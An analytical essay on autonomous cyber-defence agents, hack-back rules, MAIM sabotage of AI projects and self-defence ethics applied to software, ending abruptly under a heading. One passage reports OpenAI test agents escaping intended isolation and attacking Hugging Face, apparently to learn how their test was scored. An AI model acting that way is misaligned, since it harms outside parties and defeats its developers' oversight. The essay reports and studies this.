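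Careful preparation reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. In June 2013, Microsoft worked with the FBI against a group of botnets, which are networks of infected computers. Criminals controlled these botnets with a program called Citadel and had used them to steal more than $500 million. Microsoft used a court order to take over about 4,000 web addresses that the botnets used. The Swiss security project abuse.ch complained that more than 300 of these were its own. Its researchers had already captured them from the criminals and were using them to find infected computers and warn their owners. The project estimated that about 1,000 of the 4,000 addresses belonged to researchers.

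Microsoft had time, expert staff and a judge's approval, but it still disrupted researchers who were fighting the same criminals. An agent with a few seconds to decide might do worse. It could also be better at avoiding this mistake if researchers kept a shared list of the addresses they controlled, since software can check a list instantly. But criminals would have a reason to get their own addresses onto the list.

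### Automated defences that attack each other

At a Harvard discussion in April 2026, the computer scientist James Mickens imagined a firewall run by an AI agent that detects an intrusion, traces it to London or Berlin and attacks. He expects this would quickly come to resemble high-frequency trading, with algorithms reacting to each other in real time. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, all the panellists agreed that companies shouldn't be responsible for retaliating against hackers.

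A criminal could deliberately start a fight between Alder's and Birch's agents by attacking Birch through one of Alder's servers, and would need to fool only Birch's agent. The fight can continue only if both agents have permission to act outside their own networks, so it ends if either can only block traffic.

Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, raised a different objection at the same event. She expects "much crazier firms with many fewer lawyers" to use the permission, some of them eager to take on North Korea. She doubts that companies like Google and Microsoft would use it for precise strikes against a few servers.

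Even if reckless companies are rare, they could launch most of the strikes. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 companies are careful, and each strikes once a year and hits the right target 90% of the time. The other 20 are reckless, and each strikes 100 times a year and hits the right target 30% of the time. About half of the 2,980 strikes each year would hit the wrong target. The vetting in the August programme directly addresses this problem, but a general right to hack back would include no vetting.

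The most detailed plans for autonomous defenders come from the military, and they are more restrained than Mickens's firewall. A NATO research group led by Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory specified one in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture* (2019). The agent would run on a military computer, for example in a vehicle or drone, and fight enemy software that got into the same machine. It would use sensor data to work out the state of the computer and its surroundings, then propose responses, choose one, carry it out and check the result. It could also cooperate with other agents and learn from experience.

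Kott and colleagues want humans to be able to observe and redirect the agent, but they expect that an enemy will often cut communications. The agent must then decide on its own, and may have to delete or quarantine software. Rules of engagement govern these destructive actions, which the agent may take only on the computer it runs on.

The researchers accept that the agent will sometimes do damage, for example by deleting a file that turns out to be important. Developers should try to minimise this risk, but must weigh it against the death or destruction that an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

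As a simplified example, suppose deleting a malicious program would prevent 90 points of damage, and deleting a harmless one would cause 10. The agent should delete the program if it estimates a more than 10% chance that the program is malicious, because at exactly 10% the expected damage is 9 points whether it deletes the program or not. This low threshold makes sense when the same army benefits from a correct decision and suffers the damage from a mistake.

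An agent will strike too readily if it ignores the harm its mistakes do to others. Suppose Birch's agent can prevent 90 points of damage by disabling a server at Alder, and a mistaken strike would do 10 points of damage to Birch and 90 to Alder. If the agent counts only Birch's losses, it will strike once it is 10% sure that the server is attacking, but if it counts both companies' losses, it needs to be about 53% sure. Besides being legally convenient, confining the agent to its owner's computers makes the party that chose the agent bear most of the damage from its mistakes.

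### Whom would Hugging Face have hit?

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, was attacked on 11–13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored. Baldoni treats the incident as an early warning of what autonomous agents can do.

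Hugging Face didn't need to know any of this to block traffic or cancel stolen passwords. A counter-strike would have needed a target, and during the attack an automated defender could be expected to know, at most, where the traffic came from. If it had struck that source, the result would have depended on who owned the computers. A hosting company or another victim might have lost its systems. A strike on OpenAI's own computers might have stopped the agents, but it might also have disabled services unrelated to the test.

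The defender could instead have looked for a culprit whose past behaviour fitted the attack. Before July 2026, anyone facing a skilled intrusion by hundreds of coordinated agents would probably have suspected a criminal group or a foreign government. Striking either would have punished a party innocent of this attack and perhaps started another fight.

Even an accurate counterstrike would have hit OpenAI, which hadn't decided to attack anyone. The threat of retaliation couldn't have deterred OpenAI from an attack it didn't know about, though the prospect of paying for the damage might have made it isolate its tests more carefully. There is also no sign that the agents weighed the risk of retaliation. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it moved to contain them. A quick way to reach every major AI developer would therefore have been more useful to Hugging Face than the ability to strike back.

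Neither the August programme nor Lee's bill would have authorised a strike on OpenAI, because both are limited to foreign targets. But the defender wouldn't have known that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI itself identified its agents as the attackers, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. A rule that allows strikes only against the right party is of little use to an agent that has to decide whether to strike before anyone can identify that party.

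One incident can't show how often this will happen. Many attacks come from known criminals using servers that investigators have watched for months. But it may become harder to trace an agent to the person responsible for it. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Only about 17,000 people operated its 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. Even if Birch knew which agent had attacked it, it might not know who owned the agent or whether the owner had intended the attack.

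### Should states sabotage each other's AI projects?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply a similar idea to governments in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that each state would hold back because it knew this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

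Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference, such as damaging a training run in a way that looks like a technical fault. If that failed, a rival could move on to open cyber-attacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already roughly in this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which actions would lead to which responses, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of their projects.

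MAIM assumes that governments will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival, because the rival would either use it against them or lose control of it. It also assumes that they will notice the project in time, that their sabotage will work, and that the rival will prefer to slow down rather than retaliate.

The comparison with Cold War nuclear deterrence is imperfect because MAIM threatens to disable a project that hasn't attacked anyone yet, rather than to punish an attack afterwards. It permits even more than a rule that allows strikes on suspicion, since a state could strike without believing that an attack was imminent. It therefore has the same weakness as any rule that rewards acting early.

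Suppose a state would lose 100 points if a rival's project succeeded. Sabotage works half the time, and attempting it would lose the state 20 points through diplomatic damage and risk of war. Sabotage is worthwhile if the state thinks the project has more than a 40% chance of success. Now suppose the rival starts moving its computers underground, which would cut the chance of successful sabotage to 25%. After the move, sabotage would be worthwhile only if the state thought the project had more than an 80% chance of success. The state therefore has a reason to strike before the move is finished, even if the rival is only trying to protect itself.

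Critics have focused on detection. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that outsiders can count data centres but may miss an algorithmic improvement that greatly reduces the computing power needed. AI could also progress too fast for governments to respond, and the spying needed to track it could increase tension. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody knows exactly which step in AI development would give a state a decisive advantage.

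David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, accepts the aim but wants states to act earlier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about the point at which AI systems largely take over AI research and improve themselves. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis argues that waiting for this point leaves too little time, so states should set earlier limits that are easier to see. Earlier limits would leave more room for error, but they would also let states sabotage many projects that would never have become dangerous.

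Escalation is the other main objection. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt that sabotage could reliably stop a rival's programme and warn that attacks on AI facilities could lead to war. If covert sabotage delays a project by only a few months, the attacker has to repeat it or try something more violent, and each attempt gives the victim another reason to retaliate.

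Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that large AI projects are visible enough to rivals for deterrence to work, since they need enormous data centres and their developers are poorly protected against spies. They argue that deterrence has never required perfect information, and that a state may hold back because it doesn't know exactly how much its rival will tolerate. They also argue that the incentive to sabotage exists whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, so governments should try to manage it.

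The reply is more convincing about whether a state can detect a large project than about whether it can tell how close the project is to success. OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its own agents had done to Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. An uncertain limit can make the developer more careful, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but it can also make the rival strike too soon.

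A victim that can't tell covert sabotage from a technical fault has less reason to retaliate, but also no reason to slow down. If the sabotage is obvious enough to serve as a warning, the victim may feel it has to retaliate. And once governments expect sabotage, they may blame a rival for a training run that failed by itself, a false alarm with much more at stake than Alder's backup job.

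## Can both sides be justified in defending themselves against each other?

Suppose that on the night of Alder's backup job, a misconfigured scanner at Birch was also probing Alder's servers. Each agent mistakenly believes, on good evidence, that the other is attacking, and both strike at the same moment. Most arguments about such cases concern people, so it is easiest to treat the agents as people first and then ask what changes because they are software.

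### The facts or the evidence?

An act is permissible relative to the facts if it is right given everything that is true, including things the person can't know, and permissible relative to the evidence if it is right given what the person has good reason to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates the difference with a story by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell to ask for a phone, and she aims her shotgun at him. Shooting him would be permissible relative to her evidence but not relative to the facts.

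Neither Alder's agent nor Birch's was under attack when it decided to strike, so neither may strike if permission depends on the facts, but both may if it depends on the evidence.

The two views also disagree about striking back. Suppose only Birch's agent is mistaken. The legal scholar George Fletcher discussed a case like this, in which Dan wrongly but reasonably thinks Allan is attacking him. On the facts view, only the innocent side may use force, so Alder may strike back, Birch may not resist, and outsiders may help only Alder. On the evidence view, both may use force, and an outsider could be justified in helping either.

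The evidence view can also penalise the innocent side for understanding the situation. Many self-defence rules allow force only against an unjustified attack. If Birch's strike is justified by a reasonable mistake, and Alder's agent realises this, the agent is no longer allowed to resist, though it would have been if it had not known about the mistake.

This seems to favour the facts view. But Christopher (1994), in *Mistake of Fact in the Objective Theory of Justification*, argues that it contradicts itself when both sides are mistaken. Fletcher and another legal scholar, Paul Robinson, combine the facts view with the principle that nobody may use force against justified force, so at most one side of a fight can be justified. In the case of Alder and Birch, this leads in a circle:

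- Each agent is about to strike, so each really does need force to protect itself.
- If both strikes are justified, each is aimed at a justified strike, so neither is justified.
- If neither strike is justified, each is a necessary response to an unjustified one, so both are justified.
- One strike can't be justified and the other not, because the agents have the same beliefs and do the same thing at the same time.

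An obvious repair is to count a strike as justified only if the agent knows the facts that justify it. Both strikes would then be unjustified, because neither agent knew those facts. Each thought the other was already attacking, when the other was only about to strike by mistake.

Christopher answers with a second case, in which Cindy and Joanne, who have often fought, meet on a dark street. Neither wants to fight, but each correctly expects the other to hit her out of mistaken fear, much like Schelling's householder and burglar. Both women know the facts that make force necessary, so the repair doesn't rule out either blow, and the contradiction returns.

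Someone who goes by the facts can still escape it by giving up the principle that nobody may resist justified force, which many people already doubt. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an engineer can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one workman. Many people think the workman may defend himself even if the engineer is justified. Without the principle, Cindy and Joanne can both be justified, while Alder's and Birch's agents, who misunderstood what was happening, are not. But the facts view then no longer picks out one side of every fight as being in the right, which was much of its appeal.

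### Justified or only excused?

Someone who claims a justification accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was wrong, while someone who claims an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies being fully to blame. A person who makes a reasonable mistake may escape punishment under either defence, but the two have different consequences for everyone else. The table follows the usual account, which Christopher quotes from the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt.

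| | If Birch's strike was justified | If it was only excused |
|---|---|---|
| Should anyone blame Birch? | No | No |
| May others in the same position do the same? | Yes | No |
| May outsiders help Birch? | Yes | No |
| May outsiders stop Birch? | No | Yes |

Legal systems differ on whether someone who uses defensive force because of a reasonable mistake is justified or only excused. English-speaking countries have traditionally based justification on what the defender believed. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, Dan and Allan would both be justified if each reasonably thought the other was attacking. Someone who forms such a belief carelessly can still face prosecution for recklessness or negligence. French and German law, among others, bases justification on the facts and only excuses the mistaken defender.

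*The Role of Reasonableness in Self-Defence* defends the first approach on the grounds that a person has a right to respond to what reasonably appears to be an attack. It argues that treating reasonable mistakes about an attack as merely excused leads to implausible results when someone is defending a third party. This is relevant to Birch's agent, which mainly protects others.

Whether a defensive strike is called justified or excused may matter little for one frightened person, but it matters more for software because a company has to write the agent's rules in advance. An excuse applies only to a mistake already made, while a justification also permits the next agent in the same position to do the same thing. If Birch's strike was justified, other companies are free to give their agents the same instructions, but if it was only excused, they should write different ones, even though nobody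 blames Birch.

### Why good evidence may not be enough

In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, Bolinger thinks some reasonable mistakes wrong nobody, but that this depends on more than how good the evidence was. In one of her cases, a man follows a woman at night, stops when she stops and finally rushes at her in an alley. He only wants to scare her, but she stuns him with a taser. In another, an extremely reliable source mistakenly tells a dignitary that a certain man is an assassin, and the dignitary tasers him when he comes to shake hands. Most people think the supposed assassin has a complaint and the man in the alley doesn't, although the dignitary's evidence was excellent.

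The man in the alley could easily have avoided doing something that people know to be threatening, whereas the other man only walked up to shake hands. Bolinger thinks this difference matters because of how a community distributes the risk of mistakes. If everyone relies on their own judgement, the people who worry least about hurting the innocent strike fastest and are safest, while careful people face more danger. Everyone then has a reason to strike sooner.

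A shared rule could distribute the risk more fairly by letting people treat certain actions as signs of attack, provided that everyone knows which actions these are and can avoid them without giving up too much. A defender would also have to make a reasonable effort to get better evidence, have no evidence that the threat is false, and use no more force than a real attack would justify. Someone who gave such a sign could not then complain about a mistaken response.

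On this account, Birch's agent would wrong Alder by striking after a burst of connections, because companies routinely run backups, no public rule treats them as a threat, and the agent might have been able to check with Alder in seconds. The strike might not wrong Alder if companies had agreed to announce large transfers in advance and Alder hadn't done so. But an internet address in a country known for hacking could never be enough to justify a strike, because law-abiding companies there can't reasonably avoid having one. Bolinger similarly argues that a woman at a cash machine wrongs a black man if she mistakes him for an armed robber when he reaches for his wallet, because he can't avoid looking like a threat to her except by staying away from cash machines.

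A shared rule could also treat two agents differently even when their evidence is equally good. If companies recognise unannounced scanning as a sign of attack, but not a burst of backup traffic, then Alder's agent could strike without wronging Birch, but Birch's agent could not strike without wronging Alder. If both companies gave a recognised sign, neither strike would wrong the other side. Bolinger allows that someone who gives such a sign may still be permitted to defend themselves, so both agents could be permitted to fight, but only after each company had done something it could have avoided.

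### Soldiers who cannot know which side is just

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known defence of equal rights to kill in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill one another, as long as they obey the rules of fighting, such as not attacking civilians. Philosophers call this claim the moral equality of combatants. Walzer held that starting an unjust war is a crime, but that ordinary soldiers are not guilty of it.

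McMahan objects that soldiers resisting an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. The invaders don't gain a right to kill them just because they fight back, any more than a bank robber gains a right to shoot a guard in self-defence. Many philosophers who agree with McMahan base this view on responsibility. Chapa explains in *The Limits of Liability in War* that they think a soldier who is responsible for unjust harm can lose the right not to be killed even if he had no way of knowing that his cause was unjust.

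But a rule that only the just side may fight gives little guidance to soldiers who can't tell which side that is. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria thought rulers had a duty to investigate whether a war was just, but ordinary soldiers did not. He thought soldiers had to refuse to fight if a war seemed plainly unjust to them, but had to follow their ruler in doubtful cases, because a country whose soldiers waited until they understood the case for war would be in great danger. Chapa notes that this argument is more practical than moral.

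The practical argument can support an equal rule without implying that both sides are right. If the law allowed only soldiers on the just side to fight, both sides would claim the permission, because soldiers usually believe their own side is just. Soldiers who expected punishment merely for fighting would also have less reason to surrender or to spare prisoners. Under an equal rule, courts can still punish a soldier who kills civilians, without first settling who is right about the war. McMahan accepts that the law of war should treat soldiers on both sides alike for now, although he denies that they are morally equal. Similarly, courts let both parties to a lawsuit have a lawyer, although at most one of them may deserve to win.

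Chapa argues that the two sides can sometimes be morally equal too. On his view, people keep their right not to be killed if they have good grounds for believing they are morally obliged to fight, and soldiers on opposite sides could both meet this condition. This differs from Walzer's equality, in which both sides have lost their protection from attack. If both have kept it, killing either is harder to justify.

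The argument from ignorance fits soldiers better than it fits Birch's agent. Soldiers fight in a war that somebody else started, while an agent that may strike on suspicion decides whether there will be a fight. That puts the agent in the position of Vitoria's ruler, who had to investigate before going to war. The argument therefore gives more support to letting both agents defend themselves once a fight has begun than to letting either of them start one.

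### When every state can claim the right

International law already gives states equal permission to defend themselves. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter (1945) preserves every member's right to do so "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Luxembourg has this right as much as the United States does. Read literally, the article permits a state to defend itself only after it has been attacked.

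Many lawyers also accept defence against an attack that is about to happen, and they usually cite the *Caroline* case. In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that it had used no more force than that need required. Britain accepted this standard but maintained that its raid had met it, so the two governments agreed on the rule but disagreed about whether Britain had broken it.

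The US government argued for a looser standard in its 2002 National Security Strategy. Earlier lawyers had looked for visible preparations, such as armies massing at a border. But terrorists and states with weapons of mass destruction might give no such warning, so the government claimed the right to act even if it didn't know when or where an attack would come.

Critics replied that if one state has this right, every state does, so India and Pakistan could each use it against the other. In 2003, the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, warned that the doctrine could set a precedent for more unilateral and lawless use of force. The following year, a panel of experts he had appointed wrote, "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The American strategy had warned other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, but it didn't explain who would decide which claims were pretexts.

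The objection is strong against a general right, because each state that claims it gives its rivals another reason to strike early. It doesn't prove that every early strike is wrong, since a government might have excellent evidence and be correct. But governments can be confidently wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 after claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. The legal case relied mainly on Security Council resolutions, but the war still showed how much damage a mistaken belief about a future threat can do.

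A powerful state could reply that only responsible governments with good intelligence should have the wider right of self-defense. That would answer the objection by giving up equality between states. The arrangement would then depend on other states either trusting the powerful one to judge its own case or being too weak to stop it.

### Whose permission would a software agent use?

These arguments mostly assume that both sides have rights they can lose and duties they can break. Current AI agents have neither in the usual sense. Birch's agent has no right of its own not to be shut down, and Alder's agent can't forfeit such a right by attacking. If Alder's agent destroys Birch's files, it breaks no moral duty, but people can still be responsible for the damage because they built the agent, gave it its instructions and connected it to a network.

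The permission Birch's agent would use therefore belongs to the people who run the company and those whose data or safety it protects. They can't give the agent a permission they don't have, so if Birch's staff may not break into Alder's servers, they may not tell software to do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person blown down a well by the wind, towards someone trapped at the bottom who will be crushed unless he uses his ray gun. Neither has done anything wrong. Some philosophers think both may fight to survive, because everyone may give their own life extra weight. This is one of the clearest ways both sides could be justified without either making a mistake. But a software agent has no life of its own to favour, and philosophers disagree about whether people can pass this kind of permission to somebody acting for them.

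The people an agent protects might also refuse its help. Some philosophers think the benefit to people who refuse no longer counts in favour of using force. Suppose Birch's strike would prevent 60 points of harm to its customers but do 10 points of harm to an innocent hosting company, and that this is acceptable only if the strike prevents at least 50 points. If customers facing 20 of the 60 points have refused the use of force on their behalf, only 40 points count, and Birch may not strike.

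Excuses also work differently for autonomous agents. We excuse a homeowner partly because she is afraid and has only seconds to decide. The engineers who set the threshold for Birch's agent may have done so weeks earlier, with data showing how often its alarms were false. They could expect the agent to hit an innocent company eventually, even if they didn't know which one.

Some philosophers compare a mistaken defender to a gambler. They argue that someone who knowingly risks other people's safety should bear the resulting harm, even if the risk was reasonable. Critics think this is unfair to a homeowner who believes she has to protect her child, since she hardly chose to gamble. The criticism applies less to a company that chose, for its own benefit, to let its agent strike on suspicion.

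Birch might instead compare itself to a careful driver, but its agent is more like the mistaken homeowner, because it aims its strike at Alder on the false assumption that Alder has made itself a legitimate target. We allow driving for its benefits, even though it puts pedestrians at some risk. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that a careful driver who loses control of her car through no fault of her own keeps her right not to be harmed, while the mistaken homeowner loses hers. The driver doesn't assume that the pedestrian has lost any rights, but the homeowner treats her visitor as if he had.

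Two people in a deadly fight often can't divide the harm between them. McMahan thinks that if only one person can bear the harm, it should be whoever is more responsible, even if the difference is slight. Two companies can divide the cost of a mistake, so Alder and Birch could split the repair bill according to how careless each had been.

### Does an agent that can be restored have the same claim?

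Defensive force has to be proportionate, so a woman may not use a flamethrower to stop somebody from slapping her. Killing an attacker can be proportionate when the victim would otherwise die. If Birch can restore its agent from a copy in 10 minutes, losing the agent is usually closer to being slapped than to being killed.

The case for force then depends on what could happen during those 10 minutes. Birch might lose a few sales if the agent guards an advertising website, but patients could die if it guards the systems that run a hospital's ventilators. In the hospital case, force would be justified as defence of the patients, and that justification would be equally strong if the agent were an ordinary firewall. A future AI system with experiences or interests might also have a claim of its own, though it is hard to say how much a restored copy would make up for the system's destruction.

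Force must also be necessary. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff. The victim has a gun, but also a parachute that the gunman doesn't know about. Since the victim can jump at little risk, he shouldn't shoot. Similarly, a good backup can make force unnecessary for an agent, provided that restoring the agent prevents the harm. It won't help if the attacker is copying private data.

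Philosophers disagree about whether the gunman could complain if his victim shot him instead of jumping. Some think attackers lose only their right against necessary force. This seems to imply that the gunman could fight back if his victim shot, though supporters of the view have tried to avoid that result. Others think he lost his right by attacking, whatever alternatives his victim had. Between two agents, the first view could let a real attacker claim self-defence as soon as its victim used more force than necessary.

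Birch might have no backup because it didn't want to pay for one. The philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks that when an attacker isn't to blame, the defender's earlier choices can make force harder to justify. If Alder struck because of an honest mistake, Birch would have a weaker case for striking back than a company that never had the chance to protect itself more gently.

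## Which limits on defensive permission reduce conflict?

Any rule narrower than permission to act on suspicion disadvantages an agent that really is under attack, usually by making it wait longer or do less. The table compares the main alternatives.

| Rule | Effect on the motives for attacking | Cost to an agent that really is attacked | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force only after an attack | Weakens both, if the victim can still respond | It takes the first blow | The side that survives a first blow, usually the stronger |
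| Force only if an attack is imminent | Stops strikes against distant threats but leaves the pre-emptive motive | It has less time to act | A weaker side that is catching up |
| Proportionate force only | Weakens the pre-emptive motive but may strengthen the predatory one | It may not be able to make the attack unprofitable | The weaker side |
| Disconnect first | Weakens the pre-emptive motive | Its services go offline | The side with spare systems |
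| Shield but never strike | Weakens the pre-emptive motive, but can strengthen the predatory one if nobody enforces the ban on strikes | It can't stop the attack at its source | The side with the better shield |
| Only one side may strike | Removes that side's fear but not its temptation | The other side has no reply | The side with the permission |
| A neutral enforcer | Weakens the pre-emptive motive, but strengthens the predatory one if help is late | It has to wait for help | The weaker side, if the enforcer is impartial |
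| Ask the rival first | Weakens the pre-emptive motive if the answer is reliable | It loses time and reveals its suspicion | The side that can afford to wait |

### Waiting for the attack

A rule that permits defensive action only after an attack hurts the weaker side more. In the earlier example of a surprise attack between unequal rivals, Alder's agent is three times as strong as Birch's. Alder still wins 37.5% of the time when Birch strikes first, while Birch wins only 6% of the time when Alder does. The rule also prevents Birch from striking first, which is its best chance of winning.

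Birch may still be better off under this rule if it makes fights much rarer. Suppose permission on suspicion leads to 100 fights, and each side strikes first in half of them. Birch then loses about 66 of them. If permission after attack leads to only 10 fights, Birch loses about nine, even if Alder breaks the rule and strikes first every time.

### Imminence, proportionality and a duty to disconnect

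Requiring an attack to be imminent rules out strikes on a rival that is merely catching up. It does less to prevent strikes prompted by an alarm, when an attack may seem seconds away.

Much depends on whether the rule also restricts strikes when the agent has other options. Webster's standard in the *Caroline* case required a need for self-defence that left "no choice of means". An agent that can block traffic in a fraction of a second nearly always has another means of defence, so under that standard it could rarely justify a strike on another company's servers.

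Proportionality limits the total harm a fight can do. Suppose a mistaken strike does 10 points of harm, and each reply may do at most 80% as much harm as the strike before it. The total can't exceed 50 points, however long the exchange lasts. With a limit of 50%, it can't exceed 20. But people often overestimate their own losses, and software might too. If each side overestimates its losses by a quarter, the 80% limit lets every reply do as much harm as the previous strike, so the fight could continue indefinitely. The 50% limit still keeps the total below 27 points.

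However, a low limit may make attacking profitable. If Alder gains 6 points from an attack that does Birch 10 points of harm, and Birch is allowed to do only 5 points of harm in return, Alder still gains 1 point overall.

A duty to disconnect before striking resembles the duty to retreat that stand-your-ground laws remove. Under this duty, most of the harm from Birch's false alarms falls on Birch. If Birch cut its connection to Alder for five minutes after each of the 1,094 alarms in the earlier example, it would lose about 91 hours of service. That loss would give Birch a strong reason to improve its detector, whereas a right to strike would shift much of the harm to Alder. However, a hostile company could keep Birch offline by deliberately setting off alarms.

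### Shields can also protect an attacker

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, show that a purely defensive tool can fail to make peace safer when only one side has it. Such a tool protects its owner from a surprise attack, but also from retaliation if the owner attacks first.

The set-up resembles their model of strategic risk, except that here the two sides fight permanently after any attack. Under common knowledge, where only the temptation to attack matters, one side's shield always makes peace harder. A similar argument arose over the missile defence system that the United States began deploying in 2002. The American government said the system would only reduce the damage from an incoming strike, but Russia and China condemned it as destabilising in 2008.

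Under strategic risk, a shield also reduces its owner's fear, so its overall effect can be to make peace easier or harder. Suppose Alder and Birch are exactly at the threshold where peace becomes possible. Each would lose 3 points by attacking a peaceful rival, and each has a pre-emptive motive of 3, so both products in the test for unequal rivals are 9. Each side values a point in the next period at 90% of a point now. Birch then installs a shield that gives it 0.2 points in every period of open fighting and reduces Alder's payoff from a surprise attack by 1 point.

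Birch could now attack and wait out the retaliation behind its shield. This protection is worth 1.8 points over all later periods, so Birch's loss from attacking falls from 3 to 1.2, while Alder's rises from 3 to 4. The product of the two losses drops from 9 to 4.8, and peace is possible only if Birch's pre-emptive motive falls from 3 to below 1.6. That requires the shield to be worth more than 1.6 points to Birch in the period when Alder surprises it, or more than eight times its value in an ordinary period of fighting.

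Shields are less able to preserve the peace when the two sides care more about the future. If they valued the next period at 80% of the present one, a shield worth about 0.3 points against surprise would be enough. At 95%, Birch would profit from attacking, and no amount of protection against surprise could preserve the peace. This is because a shield reduces the disadvantage of being surprised only in the first period, but protects an attacker from retaliation in every later period. This is a concern for software, because if a period lasts a minute, the next one is worth almost as much as the present one.

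Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a shield that only one side has. If their formulas are extended to give both companies the same shield, the shield needs to be worth only 1 point against surprise instead of 1.6, because Alder's shield also makes attacking less profitable for Birch. The type of shield also matters, because offline backups mainly help a company recover from a surprise attack, while a filter that blocks every counter-strike helps just as much when the company started the fight.

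All of this assumes the owner of the shield is free to attack. If someone enforces a ban on strikes, the extra temptation to attack does little harm, so such a ban becomes more important as shields improve.

### Allies who help only the victim

The ideal protection would help an agent defend itself but not attack others. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that a defensive alliance can do this if the ally joins only after an unprovoked attack. They give NATO as an example.

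Suppose Birch has an ally instead of a shield. If Alder attacks first, the ally's help adds 0.1 points to Birch's payoff in every later period and takes 0.1 from Alder's, a total of 0.9 points for each. Birch's pre-emptive motive falls from 3 to 2.1, and Alder's loss from attacking rises from 3 to 3.9. Birch gets no help if it attacks, so its loss from attacking stays at 3. The product of the losses is now 11.7, well above the 6.3 product of the pre-emptive motives, so peace is possible.

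Under common knowledge, one side's alliance makes no difference in this model, because Birch is still just as tempted to attack. But once fear matters, the alliance always helps. It can also make up for the main weakness of permission after attack, since an ally can respond even if the first strike has completely disabled Birch's agent.

The ally has to be able to tell who attacked first. If it can't, it may end up helping to protect an aggressor. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention Taiwan, where this has been an important concern. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which replaced the United States' mutual defence treaty, deliberately contains no collective defence clause. Companies would have a harder problem, because a criminal could attack Birch through one of Alder's servers to bring Birch's allies into a fight with Alder. Allies that only helped Birch restore its systems would do much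 less damage if they were fooled.

### An enforcer who arrives late

A neutral enforcer could be a government agency or a hosting company that can disconnect both agents. In the paper that introduced their test for peace, Chassang and Padró i Miquel ask what happens if both sides expect peacekeepers to end any fight after a certain number of periods and impose a settlement.

An attacker gains nothing if peacekeepers arrive immediately, but if they arrive late, it keeps what it gained by surprise and avoids the long fight that would have punished it. Under common knowledge, the prospect of late intervention therefore makes peace harder, and promising never to intervene would be better. Under strategic risk, late intervention also gives each side less reason to strike first out of fear, because the victim of a surprise attack would be rescued.

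Suppose peace brings each company 1 point per period, which is worth 10 points if each values the next period at 90% of the present one. An agent that strikes first gets 2 points in the first period and 0.6 in each later one, while its victim gets nothing. In a simultaneous fight, each gets 0.4 per period. The enforcer's settlement gives each 0.8 per period from then on. By the earlier tests, F must be at most 10 under common knowledge, and F plus the pre-emptive motive must be below 10 under strategic risk.

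| What happens to the victim | When the enforcer arrives | F | Pre-emptive motive | Total | Peace under strategic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays disabled | Never | 7.4 | 4.0 | 11.4 | No |
| Stays disabled | After 1 period | 9.2 | 0.4 | 9.6 | Yes |
| Stays disabled | After 5 periods | 8.6 | 1.6 | 10.2 | No |
| Recovers after 1 period and fights on equal terms | Never | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | Yes |
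| Recovers after 1 period and fights on equal terms | After 1 period | 9.2 | 0.4 | 9.6 | Yes, but only just |

When the victim stays disabled, the enforcer makes attacking more tempting but reduces fear even more. In this example, the enforcer has to arrive within three periods. When the victim can recover and fight back, the enforcer mainly protects the attacker from retaliation. A rescue service would therefore be most useful for companies that can't restore their own systems.

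The settlement in this model treats both sides alike, regardless of who started the fight. An enforcer that could identify and penalize the attacker would also reduce the incentive to attack.

Giving permission to only one rival is simpler, but it leaves that rival to judge its own case. If only Alder may strike and Birch obeys the rule, Alder has nothing to fear from Birch but might still attack for gain, and Birch can't legally respond. Some players in the red-button experiments attacked even when their partner couldn't attack them. Giving the permission to the weaker side would offset some of the stronger side's advantage, but powerful companies probably wouldn't accept that.

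### Asking before striking

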